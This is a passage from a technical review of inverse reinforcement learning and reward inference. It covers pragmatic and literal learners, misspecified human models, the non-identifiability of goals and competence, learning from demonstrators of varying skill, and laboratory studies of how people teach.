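The pragmatic learner with an ordinary walker has the lowest score. Grass is forbidden half the time, and the learner then gives the truth a probability of 4/5, which scores −0.223. When grass is allowed, the walker steps on it half the time, which scores 0, and otherwise takes the pavement, which scores −1.609 because the learner gave the truth a probability of only 1/5. The average is −0.514.

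The theorem counts someone as teaching only if their effort to teach doesn't make a literal learner worse off, and even the standard model of a teacher can fail this condition. Suppose a person is going to one of two doors and the learner has to work out which. Someone who isn't teaching walks straight to the door and almost never pauses in the hall, which would fit either door equally well. A teacher with α = 1 chooses each action in proportion to the belief in the truth it gives the literal learner. That belief is 1 for walking straight there and 1/2 for pausing, so the teacher pauses a third of the time.

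The literal learner then learns less from the teacher than from the ordinary walker. A pragmatic learner watching the ordinary walker still identifies the door almost every time, so the theorem's comparison reverses. A teacher with a high α would hardly ever pause, and the theorem would hold again. This matters for people who intend to teach but do it badly, because intent alone doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition.

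### What a designer can conclude

Milli and Dragan compare a literal learner watching a teacher with a pragmatic learner watching someone who isn't teaching, so the two pairs differ in both the human and the learner. A designer can choose only the learner. For a given human, the theorem shows that the learner with the right assumption about whether the person is teaching does at least as well as the other. This is the pragmatic learner if the person is teaching and the literal learner if they aren't.

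A designer who cares only about the worse of the two average payoffs can choose the literal learner from the ranking alone. Both learners do worst with a literal human, and the literal learner does at least as well as the other in that case. A designer who cares about the average over all users also needs to know how common teaching is and how much each mistake lowers the payoff.

Let p be the probability that the human is teaching. Choosing the pragmatic learner gains U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0) if the human is teaching and loses U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1) otherwise. The pragmatic learner is therefore better on average when

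p > loss / (loss + gain).

This break-even point follows from Milli and Dragan's four payoffs, though they don't calculate it. In the grass example the loss is 0.037 and the gain is 0.027, so the break-even probability is about 0.57. A designer should choose the pragmatic learner if they think 70% of users will teach, and the literal learner if they think 40% will.

The break-even probability depends on how the learner is scored and what kind of teacher it expects. With α = 2, it rises to about 0.65, because the pragmatic learner draws a stronger conclusion from the pavement and is penalized more when it is wrong. If only the learner's single best guess counts, the two learners do equally well in this example. Both guess "allowed" after seeing grass and "forbidden" after seeing pavement, so both are right 87.5% of the time with a teacher and 75% without one.

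A designer can also build a learner that allows for both kinds of human. If half of all walkers are teaching, a walker who is allowed on the grass takes the pavement 3/8 of the time. A learner built on this assumption assigns a probability of 3/11 to grass being allowed after it sees a walker take the pavement. Its average score is −0.403, compared with −0.409 for the literal learner and −0.413 for the pragmatic one. The advantage is small and depends on knowing roughly what share of walkers are teaching.

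Some simulations compare only matched pairs of learner and tutor, which doesn't help with this choice. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a pragmatic learner with a teaching tutor scored a perfect 1 on a combined measure of inferring and reaching goals, while a literal learner with a naive tutor scored 0.82. Part of the difference comes from the tutor, since even a literal learner learned faster from the teaching tutor. The paper also reports that pragmatic learning helped further when the tutor was teaching, as the theorem's first inequality predicts.

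### When a literal learner can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fisac argue that average payoffs fail to capture whether the human can get the robot to do what they want. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot the fourth, each either at the side or on top. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gains 1 point for each correctly placed block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

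Suppose the robot starts with a belief b that the person wants the wide shape, and the person places a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape, and isn't thinking about the robot, always does this. Someone who wants the tall shape does it half the time, because both orders work. Bayes' rule gives a literal robot a new belief in the wide shape of

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the belief rises only to 1/3. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and put its own block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. So someone who wants the wide shape cannot get it. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, however rational the robot believes the person to be.

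Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It appears when the best actions for one goal are also best for another goal. If the true goal has k best actions, all of which are among the m best actions for a rival goal, then a literal learner's belief in the true goal after one action can't exceed

m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

The grass example has the same ceiling. If grass is forbidden there is one acceptable surface, and if it is allowed there are two, so a literal learner that starts with a 1/2 probability that grass is forbidden can rise only to 2/3 after seeing one step on the pavement. After five independent choices of pavement, it would be 97% sure. The problem is most serious when the robot has to act after seeing very little, as it does with the last block.

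### How the pragmatic robot escapes the ceiling

To design a pragmatic robot, Lazarski and Fisac first imagine a literal robot that usually chooses the better action but sometimes chooses a worse one. They then ask how a person who anticipated that robot's response would act.

With b = 0.2 and the robot's reliability parameter set to 1, the literal robot puts its block at the side 34% of the time after seeing a block placed at the side. After seeing a block on top, it puts its own block on top 12% of the time. The person's expected scores are:

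| | Person places block at the side | Person places block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape does better by placing a block on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt and makes a slip less likely, while someone who wants the wide shape does better by placing it at the side. A pragmatic robot that expects this reasoning can treat a block at the side as conclusive evidence for the wide shape, even if it initially gave that shape a probability of only 0.2. It then completes the wide shape.

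This result depends on the slips. A literal robot that always took the better action would complete the tall shape after either move, so the person would have no reason to prefer either one. Slips create small differences between the moves, which the person and robot can use to agree on a signal because a perfectly rational person acts on even a tiny difference.

One round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies in what Lazarski and Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, each goal must have its own signalling actions, which a person pursuing any other goal would not choose. The games must also have "zero-cost pedagogy", meaning that after the signal the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

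The blocks meet both conditions. The paperclip game doesn't, because the person who slightly preferred staples had to give up 0.02 to send the right signal.

For action-separable games, the computation grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions, and robot actions. The general problem is much harder. For repeated games, the algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* approach about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general, unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same.

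The certainty in the block example requires an almost perfectly rational human. Applying the paper's formulas with b = 0.2 and the imagined robot's reliability at 1, a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side ends up with the following beliefs:

| Person's reliability, β | Belief in the wide shape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

β must be above about 2.7 for the belief to pass one half and the robot to build the right shape. If the imagined literal robot is more reliable, it slips less often, so the person has less reason to prefer the informative move. With the robot's parameter at 5, the person's β would have to be about 20.

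The example is also a weak test of whether the robot understands the person, though it shows that the person can control the outcome. At this point in the game, a fully confident pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever the person does, because the person's own choice then determines the shape. A robot that ignored the person and always chose the side would do equally well.

### Do the two papers conflict?

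The ranking holds for the blocks too. With b = 0.2, the average payoffs are 2 for a teaching human with a pragmatic robot, 1.6 for a teaching human with a literal robot, 1.6 for a literal human with a literal robot, and 1.2 for a literal human with a pragmatic robot. Replacing the literal robot with a pragmatic one gains 0.4 if the human is teaching and loses 0.4 if the human is literal, so the break-even probability is 0.5. For any b below 1/3, this probability is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b), which is 0.78 when b is 0.1 and 0.14 when b is 0.3. When b is 1/3 or more, the literal robot no longer makes the mistake, so the two robots do equally well.

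The averages hide a difference between people with different goals. For someone who isn't teaching, the payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the wide shape | 0 | 2 |
| Wants the tall shape | 2 | 1 |

The literal robot always fails the person with the unusual goal. The pragmatic robot always serves that person, but half the time it builds the wrong shape for someone with the common goal who started at the side. Designers should choose the literal robot, as Milli and Dragan suggest, if they average over goals first and then look at the worse kind of human, but they should choose the pragmatic robot if they want every individual to have some chance of success.

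Lazarski and Fisac claim that pragmatic robots respond more to human cues whether or not their model of the human is accurate. This is true of the blocks, where the person's move alone determines the shape. The added responsiveness is more useful to someone who knows which move leads to which shape than to someone who places a block without thinking about the robot. Lazarski and Fisac's result concerns what the person who knows the moves can achieve, while Milli and Dragan's concerns the person who isn't thinking about the robot.

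The papers disagree about what to build. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be easier for people to teach, while Lazarski and Fisac think that simple robots can leave people unable to correct them. Only Milli and Dragan used human data. In that data, the pragmatic learner did slightly worse than the literal one, even when people were trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac had no human participants, so it remains open whether people would discover the signals on their own.

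### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan prove that giving a pragmatic learner a more accurate model of how people behave can make it worse at inferring their goals.

The proof uses nine observations of people who each have one of two goals, A or B. The three possible actions can be called left, middle and right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
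| Goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models both predict that people with goal A go left with probability 2/3 and to the middle with probability 1/3. For people with goal B, the first model predicts the middle with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3, which matches the data exactly. The second model swaps these two probabilities.

The first model predicts the nine actions better. It gives them a joint probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, four times what the second model gives them.

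To infer goals, the learner starts with equal belief in A and B. Left and right are conclusive under both models, so only the three middle actions matter. One of the people who took them had goal A and two had goal B. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after a middle action, so it assigns the three true goals together a probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. The second model gives goal A a probability of 1/3 and goal B a probability of 2/3, so it assigns them (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148 and is better at inferring the goals. In the paper, the last exponent is 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the result, but the data include only two people with goal B who took a middle action.

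This example relies on the learner starting with the wrong prior. The learner thinks the two goals are equally common, but goal B is twice as common as goal A in the data. The second model's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the learner starts with the correct probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the better predictor again gets the better score.

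A model can predict people better but infer their goals worse even when the prior isn't bad. Suppose one model captures how fast people walk but not how their routes depend on their goals, while another is wrong about speed but right about routes. The first could predict recordings of people better overall and still be useless for inferring where they want to go. Milli and Dragan therefore suggest fitting models directly to infer goals well, although this is harder to compute because every calculation involves all the possible goals.

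*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a similar approach. It collects behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and trains a system to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a separate model of the human. Such a system could learn what teaching looks like without an explicit description of it. But it could infer the wrong reward if the people in its training data were teaching and the people it later observes are not.

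### How much error can a learner tolerate?

A model of a human can be wrong about many things, including teaching intent. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove a pessimistic and an optimistic result about such errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

The pessimistic result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum that the range of possible rewards allows. This demonstrator differs from the model only in the probabilities of the exact actions in the data, such as a steering angle of precisely 12.3 degrees. The authors consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

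The optimistic result assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as the reward changes. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2 / c) × model error,

where c measures how sharply the behaviour distinguishes between rewards. The model error is the average log-probability lost by predicting the person's actions with the model instead of their true probabilities. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. In tests with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small model errors did not lead to large reward errors.

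Hong and colleagues prove that a better model of people lowers the upper limit on inference error. The error itself can still rise or fall under that limit, so the theorem does not establish their conclusion that better models will give steadily better inferences, and it is compatible with Milli and Dragan's result. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large improvement in prediction should eventually help, but a small one might not.

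The type of error also matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error in that assumption, while a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate many kinds. For example, if a person has β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones, but the best actions stay the same.

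A Boltzmann learner free to infer any reward will generally treat the most frequent action in each situation as the best one. It can therefore cope with a teacher who chooses the clearest of several equally good routes. It will go wrong if the teacher regularly takes a detour to show the learner something, because it will conclude the detour is worth taking for its own sake.

None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how much people discount later rewards, or about how actions lead to outcomes. For example, a learner that assumes people are patient may mistake impatience for a difference in taste. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this analysis and gives exact conditions for the errors each standard model can tolerate.

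More data doesn't necessarily help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the objective, or who act either more randomly or less randomly than the learner assumes. The learner converges on a reward that fits their behaviour and is close to the true one, but no number of demonstrations removes the remaining difference. A mistake about teaching intent may not last as long when there are only a few possible goals. On the lawn, for example, either learner will discover that grass is allowed as soon as the person steps on it.

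A learner might try to infer both the reward and the person's way of behaving from the same demonstrations. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate the two, because some bad explanations are always just as simple, such as one in which the person wanted to do exactly what they did. One way around this is to use evidence from tasks with known rewards, as *Supervised Reward Inference* does.

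People can also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from a human who is still learning, and notes that earlier work on imperfect humans assumed a fixed way of behaving. Someone who gets a household robot may just do the chores at first, then start teaching after seeing how the robot responds. The best assumption about that person would then change from literal to pragmatic.

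## The mathematics of learning from skilled and unskilled behaviour

A learner that knows whether someone is teaching still has to account for how skilled they are. Skilled behaviour is usually better to copy, but it doesn't always reveal more about the reward. A demonstrator who never makes mistakes may show which option is better, but not by how much.

### How slips reveal the size of a preference

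Suppose the drivers of a delivery firm can reach a depot by the motorway or by a back road, and the motorway is better by a reward gap Δ. Under Boltzmann rationality, a driver takes the motorway with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Suppose the learner knows that the gap is either 1 or 3. A driver with β = 1 takes the motorway 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Over 20 trips, that means about five trips on the back road if the gap is 1 and one if it is 3, so the learner can usually tell which gap is correct. A driver with β = 10 would take the back road about once in 22,000 trips if the gap were 1 and once in ten trillion if it were 3, so in practice the learner finds out only that the motorway is better.

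| Driver's reliability, β | Back-road trips per 1,000 if the gap is 1 | Back-road trips per 1,000 if the gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 475 | 426 |
| 1 | 269 | 47 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |

A driver with β = 0 chooses at random and reveals nothing, so the most informative drivers have an intermediate β. They make mistakes often enough for the learner to notice, but less often when more is at stake.

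If its roads never changed, the firm could just copy its best driver, but it needs to know the size of the gap to respond to changes. For example, after a new motorway toll of 2 points, the firm should keep using the motorway if the gap was 3 but not if it was 1.

The learner also has to know β, since a wrong value rescales the inferred gap. The number 47 appears twice in the table because only the product βΔ affects the result.

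### When irrational demonstrators are more informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves a general version of this result. One action is worth θ, a whole number of at least 1, and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person takes the valuable action whatever θ is, so watching them reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a probability that is different for every θ, so a learner that knows β and the exact probability can work out θ. In the proof, the learner is given that probability, but a real learner has to estimate it from choices. With β = 1, it would need billions of choices to tell θ = 20 from θ = 21.

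Chan and colleagues also simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. They gave the learner an exact model of each person's bias. In small random environments, the learner inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a rational one for at least one setting of every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

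In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough, and merged otherwise. From this difference, the learner gained about half of the possible information about the weight. The worse driver was therefore more informative, even though we would not want a car to copy the overtaking.

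The advantage can disappear if the learner has the wrong model. When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. A rough model of the bias often helped, even with the wrong degree of short-sightedness, but Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from biased people than from rational ones requires a precise model.

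### Why behaviour can't separate goals from competence

The proof mentioned earlier, that a preference for simple explanations can't separate goals from biases, comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

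p(R) = π.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the odds that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards.

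For any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can be defined to cover those too.

Such a planner looks contrived, so it is natural to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

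- The person has no preferences and would act this way regardless.
- The person gets a point for each thing they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for each thing they actually do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these programs needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer but don't prove it, though they do prove that each one has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues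 it in exactly the wrong way.

Some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows how people plan. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. In the standard model, choice probabilities determine only the differences in long-term value between actions. A learner can always fit the observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, but that reward may give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

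Rawat and Rust describe several remedies for this milder problem. It helps if the learner already knows the reward for one action in each state, observes the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or watches experts who plan over different horizons. But all of these remedies assume that the form of planning is known, so they don't rule out the mirror image.

### What extra assumptions can achieve

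People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A machine would need some of these assumptions to make similar judgements.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few assumptions help. They simulated demonstrators with different biases on small grids and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. They assumed that a demonstrator planned the same way on every grid. In one version they also gave the network the true rewards for some grids, and in another they started by assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They then measured what share of the maximum reward an optimal planner would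 earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Same planning on every grid, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Same planning on every grid, and close to optimal | 86% |
| Same planning on every grid, and nothing else | 3% |

The learner in the bottom row failed almost completely at inferring goals, but it was the best at predicting actions. On new grids, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner that started from near-optimality. This can happen because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a wrong reward and a wrong planner can cancel out.

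When the demonstrator was in fact optimal, the learned planners achieved about 87% of the maximum, compared with 98% for a learner with an exact planning algorithm. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach needed better neural planners to be practical.

Knowing the reward can help reveal competence in people as well. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. If we assume that a server wants to win the game, we can infer from their choice of serves which ones they believe work. Without that assumption, an observer could not distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual goal.

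The same problem arises with the comparisons used to train language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the reward gap between two answers by a rationality score that depends on facts about the annotator. Doubling every score and halving every reward gap leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So does reversing the sign of both, which turns experts into people who reliably prefer worse answers. The paper separates rewards from rationality by fixing part of the score's formula in advance, but the data alone can't show whether that part is correct.

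### Learning from several demonstrators of different skill

Comparing demonstrators who share a goal reveals their relative skill. Suppose one driver takes the motorway 73% of the time and another takes it 95%. In the Boltzmann model, the second driver's β is three times the first's. But their choices don't determine the absolute values, which could be 1 and 3 if the two routes differ in reward by 1, or 2 and 6 if they differ by one half.

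Outside information about demonstrators' skill can determine how much better one option is than another. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) combine an optimal expert with weaker ones whose maximum shortfall is known. Suppose an expert driver always takes the motorway, while a weaker driver always takes the back road and is known to lose at most 2 points per trip. The expert's choice shows that the motorway is at least as good as the back road, and the weaker driver's choice shows that it is better by at most 2 points. If the only possible differences are 1 and 3 points, the difference must be 1.

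The weaker driver helps here because they behave differently from the expert and do nearly as well. If they had also taken the motorway, the learner would have gained nothing. A 5-point limit on their shortfall would have been too loose to rule out a 3-point gap. Poiani and colleagues also prove that accurately estimating the remaining set of rewards is statistically harder with the extra experts, even though the set is smaller.

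Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without an optimal expert. Their method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator falls short of optimal performance by no more than a stated maximum. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the rewards that could be inferred from an optimal expert, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators' strengths together cover enough of the task.

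They tested this on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut and walked past the rest. From the remaining rewards, the method picked the one that best separated the demonstrators from a much worse baseline. With one demonstrator, the truly best behaviour fell 0.389 short of optimal under the inferred reward. With 20, the shortfall was 0.043. A standard method that fits one reward to all the pooled behaviour barely improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut, which made it look unattractive in the pooled data.

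An experiment with a small language model on arithmetic problems had a similar result. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one of five tools, such as addition or division, correctly and the other four incorrectly. Kim and colleagues' method ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

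These methods are still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's limit, because the stated maximum shortfalls are assumptions about competence. If a maximum is set too low, the method may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the maximums when they are unknown, and acknowledge that a more principled approach is still needed. Other algorithms, covered in a later section, estimate each teacher's skill from the data.

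### Why flawless demonstrations can make poor training data

Expert demonstrations give an imitation learning system few examples of how to recover from mistakes. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving rarely show how to get back from the edge. A system trained on those recordings will eventually drift a little into a position it has seldom seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

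Suppose an imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the lane at each step and never returns. It will spend an average of 4.9 steps out of the lane on a 100-step trip and 18.8 on a 200-step trip. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course because the imitator has twice as many chances to leave the lane and more time to remain outside it afterwards. Researchers call this growth compounding error. If the imitator always recovered on the next step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

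*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that compounding error can occur even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably in a well-behaved environment, and that a learner can avoid it if the expert's data cover enough situations. A system that learns a reward instead of copying actions can also correct its errors by planning, if it knows what its actions will do. For example, a driving system that knows how the car responds to steering can plan its own way back to the lane.

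An expert can also help an imitator with its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reaches. The learner then retrains on all the answers collected so far, and the process repeats. In the paper's experiments, DAgger trained one program to steer in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and another to play Super Mario Bros.

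Experts may not be good at providing the labels DAgger requires. For example, an experienced driver may rarely have been halfway off the road, but has to say how to steer from there while someone else controls the car.

### Experts who show mistakes on purpose

An expert who is teaching can demonstrate the missing recoveries. A driving instructor might let the car drift towards the edge and then steer it back, whereas someone driving to work would avoid the edge.

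When an instructor deliberately drifts from the middle of the lane to demonstrate how to recover, the learner must know to copy only the recovery. If the instructor does this on 10 out of 100 passes, a system that copies the recordings exactly will learn to drift 10% of the time. The instructor can prevent this by starting those recordings at the edge of the lane, so that they contain only the recovery.

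Deliberate mistakes could also show how strong a preference is. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to behave irrationally, for instance short-sightedly, when they demonstrate tasks to robots. An expert driver could take the back road on 27% of trips to show that the motorway is better by 1 point, or on 5% to show that it is better by 3. This works if the learner interprets the choices with β = 1. A learner that assumed the driver was an ordinary expert with β = 10 would infer gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 points, and avoid the toll road in both cases. Chan and colleagues didn't test the idea on people.

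Teaching can also change how reliable a demonstrator is on different parts of a task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first receives ordinary demonstrations and then asks for more that focus on particular features. The robot's model gives the new demonstrations a high rationality setting (β) for the requested features and a low one for the rest. For example, someone asked to show how far a cup should stay from a laptop may be careful about distance and careless about speed. A learner that used a single β for the whole demonstration would mistake this carelessness for a preference about speed.

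Novices make mistakes without planning to. A learner driver will drift across the lane, for example, and an expert can then label how to recover from each position. This resembles DAgger, except that a novice drives instead of the machine. However, the novice may not make the same mistakes as the machine, so the recordings could still miss situations where the machine needs correction.

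## Laboratory experiments on how people show a task and what observers learn

The models of teaching predict that someone who is teaching will choose different examples or actions from someone who is only doing the task, and that a learner who knows the person is teaching will draw stronger conclusions from the same evidence. Psychologists have tested these predictions on students, online workers and young children. Adults usually do change their behaviour when they teach, but how much observers gain from knowing that the person is teaching varies between experiments.

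### Choosing examples for a learner

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with the rectangle game and two other tasks. In the game, 18 undergraduates saw a series of rectangles and marked two points for each one to help an imaginary learner find it. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangles were in the corners, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. With the same adjustment, 97% of the points outside were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

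The same students then switched roles and drew rectangles to fit points they believed a teacher had picked. Another 26 students did this without having taught first. Given two points inside the rectangle, both groups drew rectangles with the points near the corners, as if they expected a teacher to mark corners. A control group of 29 had no teacher and chose their own points to ask about. They showed no preference for corners, but the comparison is imperfect because they also saw different points.

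A task with cards avoids this problem. The researchers laid out 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and asked 28 students to pick three that would teach somebody how the lengths varied. A random draw would most often give three lines of medium length. Nearly half of the students picked one short, one medium and one long line, which conveys the typical length and the range.

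Another 84 people saw three cards and rated how likely it was that new lines, from 1 to 28 millimetres long, belonged to the same set. Some saw cards that a student had picked for teaching, and others saw cards drawn at random. Separately, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the cards and told others that the choice was random. People who believed a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever cards they saw. This fits the model, because a teacher would probably have included a longer line if the set contained one. This result is the paper's clearest evidence that adults take a teacher's intent into account, since the belief changed while the examples stayed the same.

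The last task was about cause and effect. Three made-up properties could switch each other on, and 30 students who knew the links chose two properties to switch on for a learner. They could choose the same property twice, so there were six possible pairs. Across these pairs, the students' preferences correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97, depending on how the properties were linked.

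Learners in this task faced some ambiguous cases. For example, a teacher switches on A twice, and B and C come on both times. A might cause both B and C directly, or A might cause B, which then causes C. A teacher demonstrating this chain would probably have switched on A and then B, to show that B affects C. A learner who trusts the teacher should therefore lean towards thinking that A causes both directly.

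Students who had taught first showed every effect that the model predicted for learners, while those who hadn't taught showed only some.

| Group | Predicted effects found, rectangles | Predicted effects found, cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taught first, then learned from a teacher | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Learned from a teacher without teaching first | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Learned without a teacher | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

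Shafto and colleagues write that the control groups showed none of the effects, but one of their tests in the cause-and-effect task found a significant effect. They suggest that people who have taught remember which examples are useful, so they don't have to work out a teacher's reasoning from scratch. If that is right, adults who have never taught a subject may be only partly pragmatic when they learn it.

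The best examples also depend on what the learner can perceive. Shafto and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Avrahami and colleagues in which adults taught categories of semicircles that differed in size and the angle of a line. Neighbouring semicircles were difficult to tell apart, and people picked examples well away from the boundary between categories, whereas teachers in the rectangle experiment had marked points just outside the rectangle's boundary. The model reproduces the semicircle teachers' choice if it includes error in how the learner perceives the examples.

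### Showing a route

In *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 machine learning conference paper, Ho and colleagues tested whether people also change their actions when they teach. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. The researchers recruited 60 people and excluded one because of missing data. On each trial, they told participants which goal held the reward. The doing group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached, while the showing group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them.

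Two of the goals could each be reached by routes of equal length, one of which made the destination clear earlier. The showing group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The paper gives the maximum as 3 for each goal but lists only two trials for one of them, which may partly explain that goal's lower scores. The showing group chose the clearer route more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed it to the partner anyway.

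The model predicted no difference between the groups for the remaining goal, in the lower right corner. However, the showing group changed direction more than once on the way there in an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the doing group. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved like this to signal a straight path to the corner, which they could only approximate with horizontal and vertical steps.

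The second experiment used the grid of coloured tiles. Each colour (orange, purple or cyan) was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible combinations. After a practice phase, 29 people crossed the grid for points under each combination, knowing which colours were safe. Another 29 did the same, but knew that a partner would watch their route without seeing the points and would then cross a different grid. This second group expected to receive the partner's winnings as well as their own.

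The showing group revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group. They also spread their visits more evenly over the safe colours. Once they had reached a coloured tile, 87% of their visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% in the doing group. A route over white tiles would have been just as safe, but would have given an observer no information about the colours.

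Both groups earned about the same reward because people could cross safe tiles any number of times without penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people signal when doing so doesn't reduce their reward, but not what they would give up to signal.

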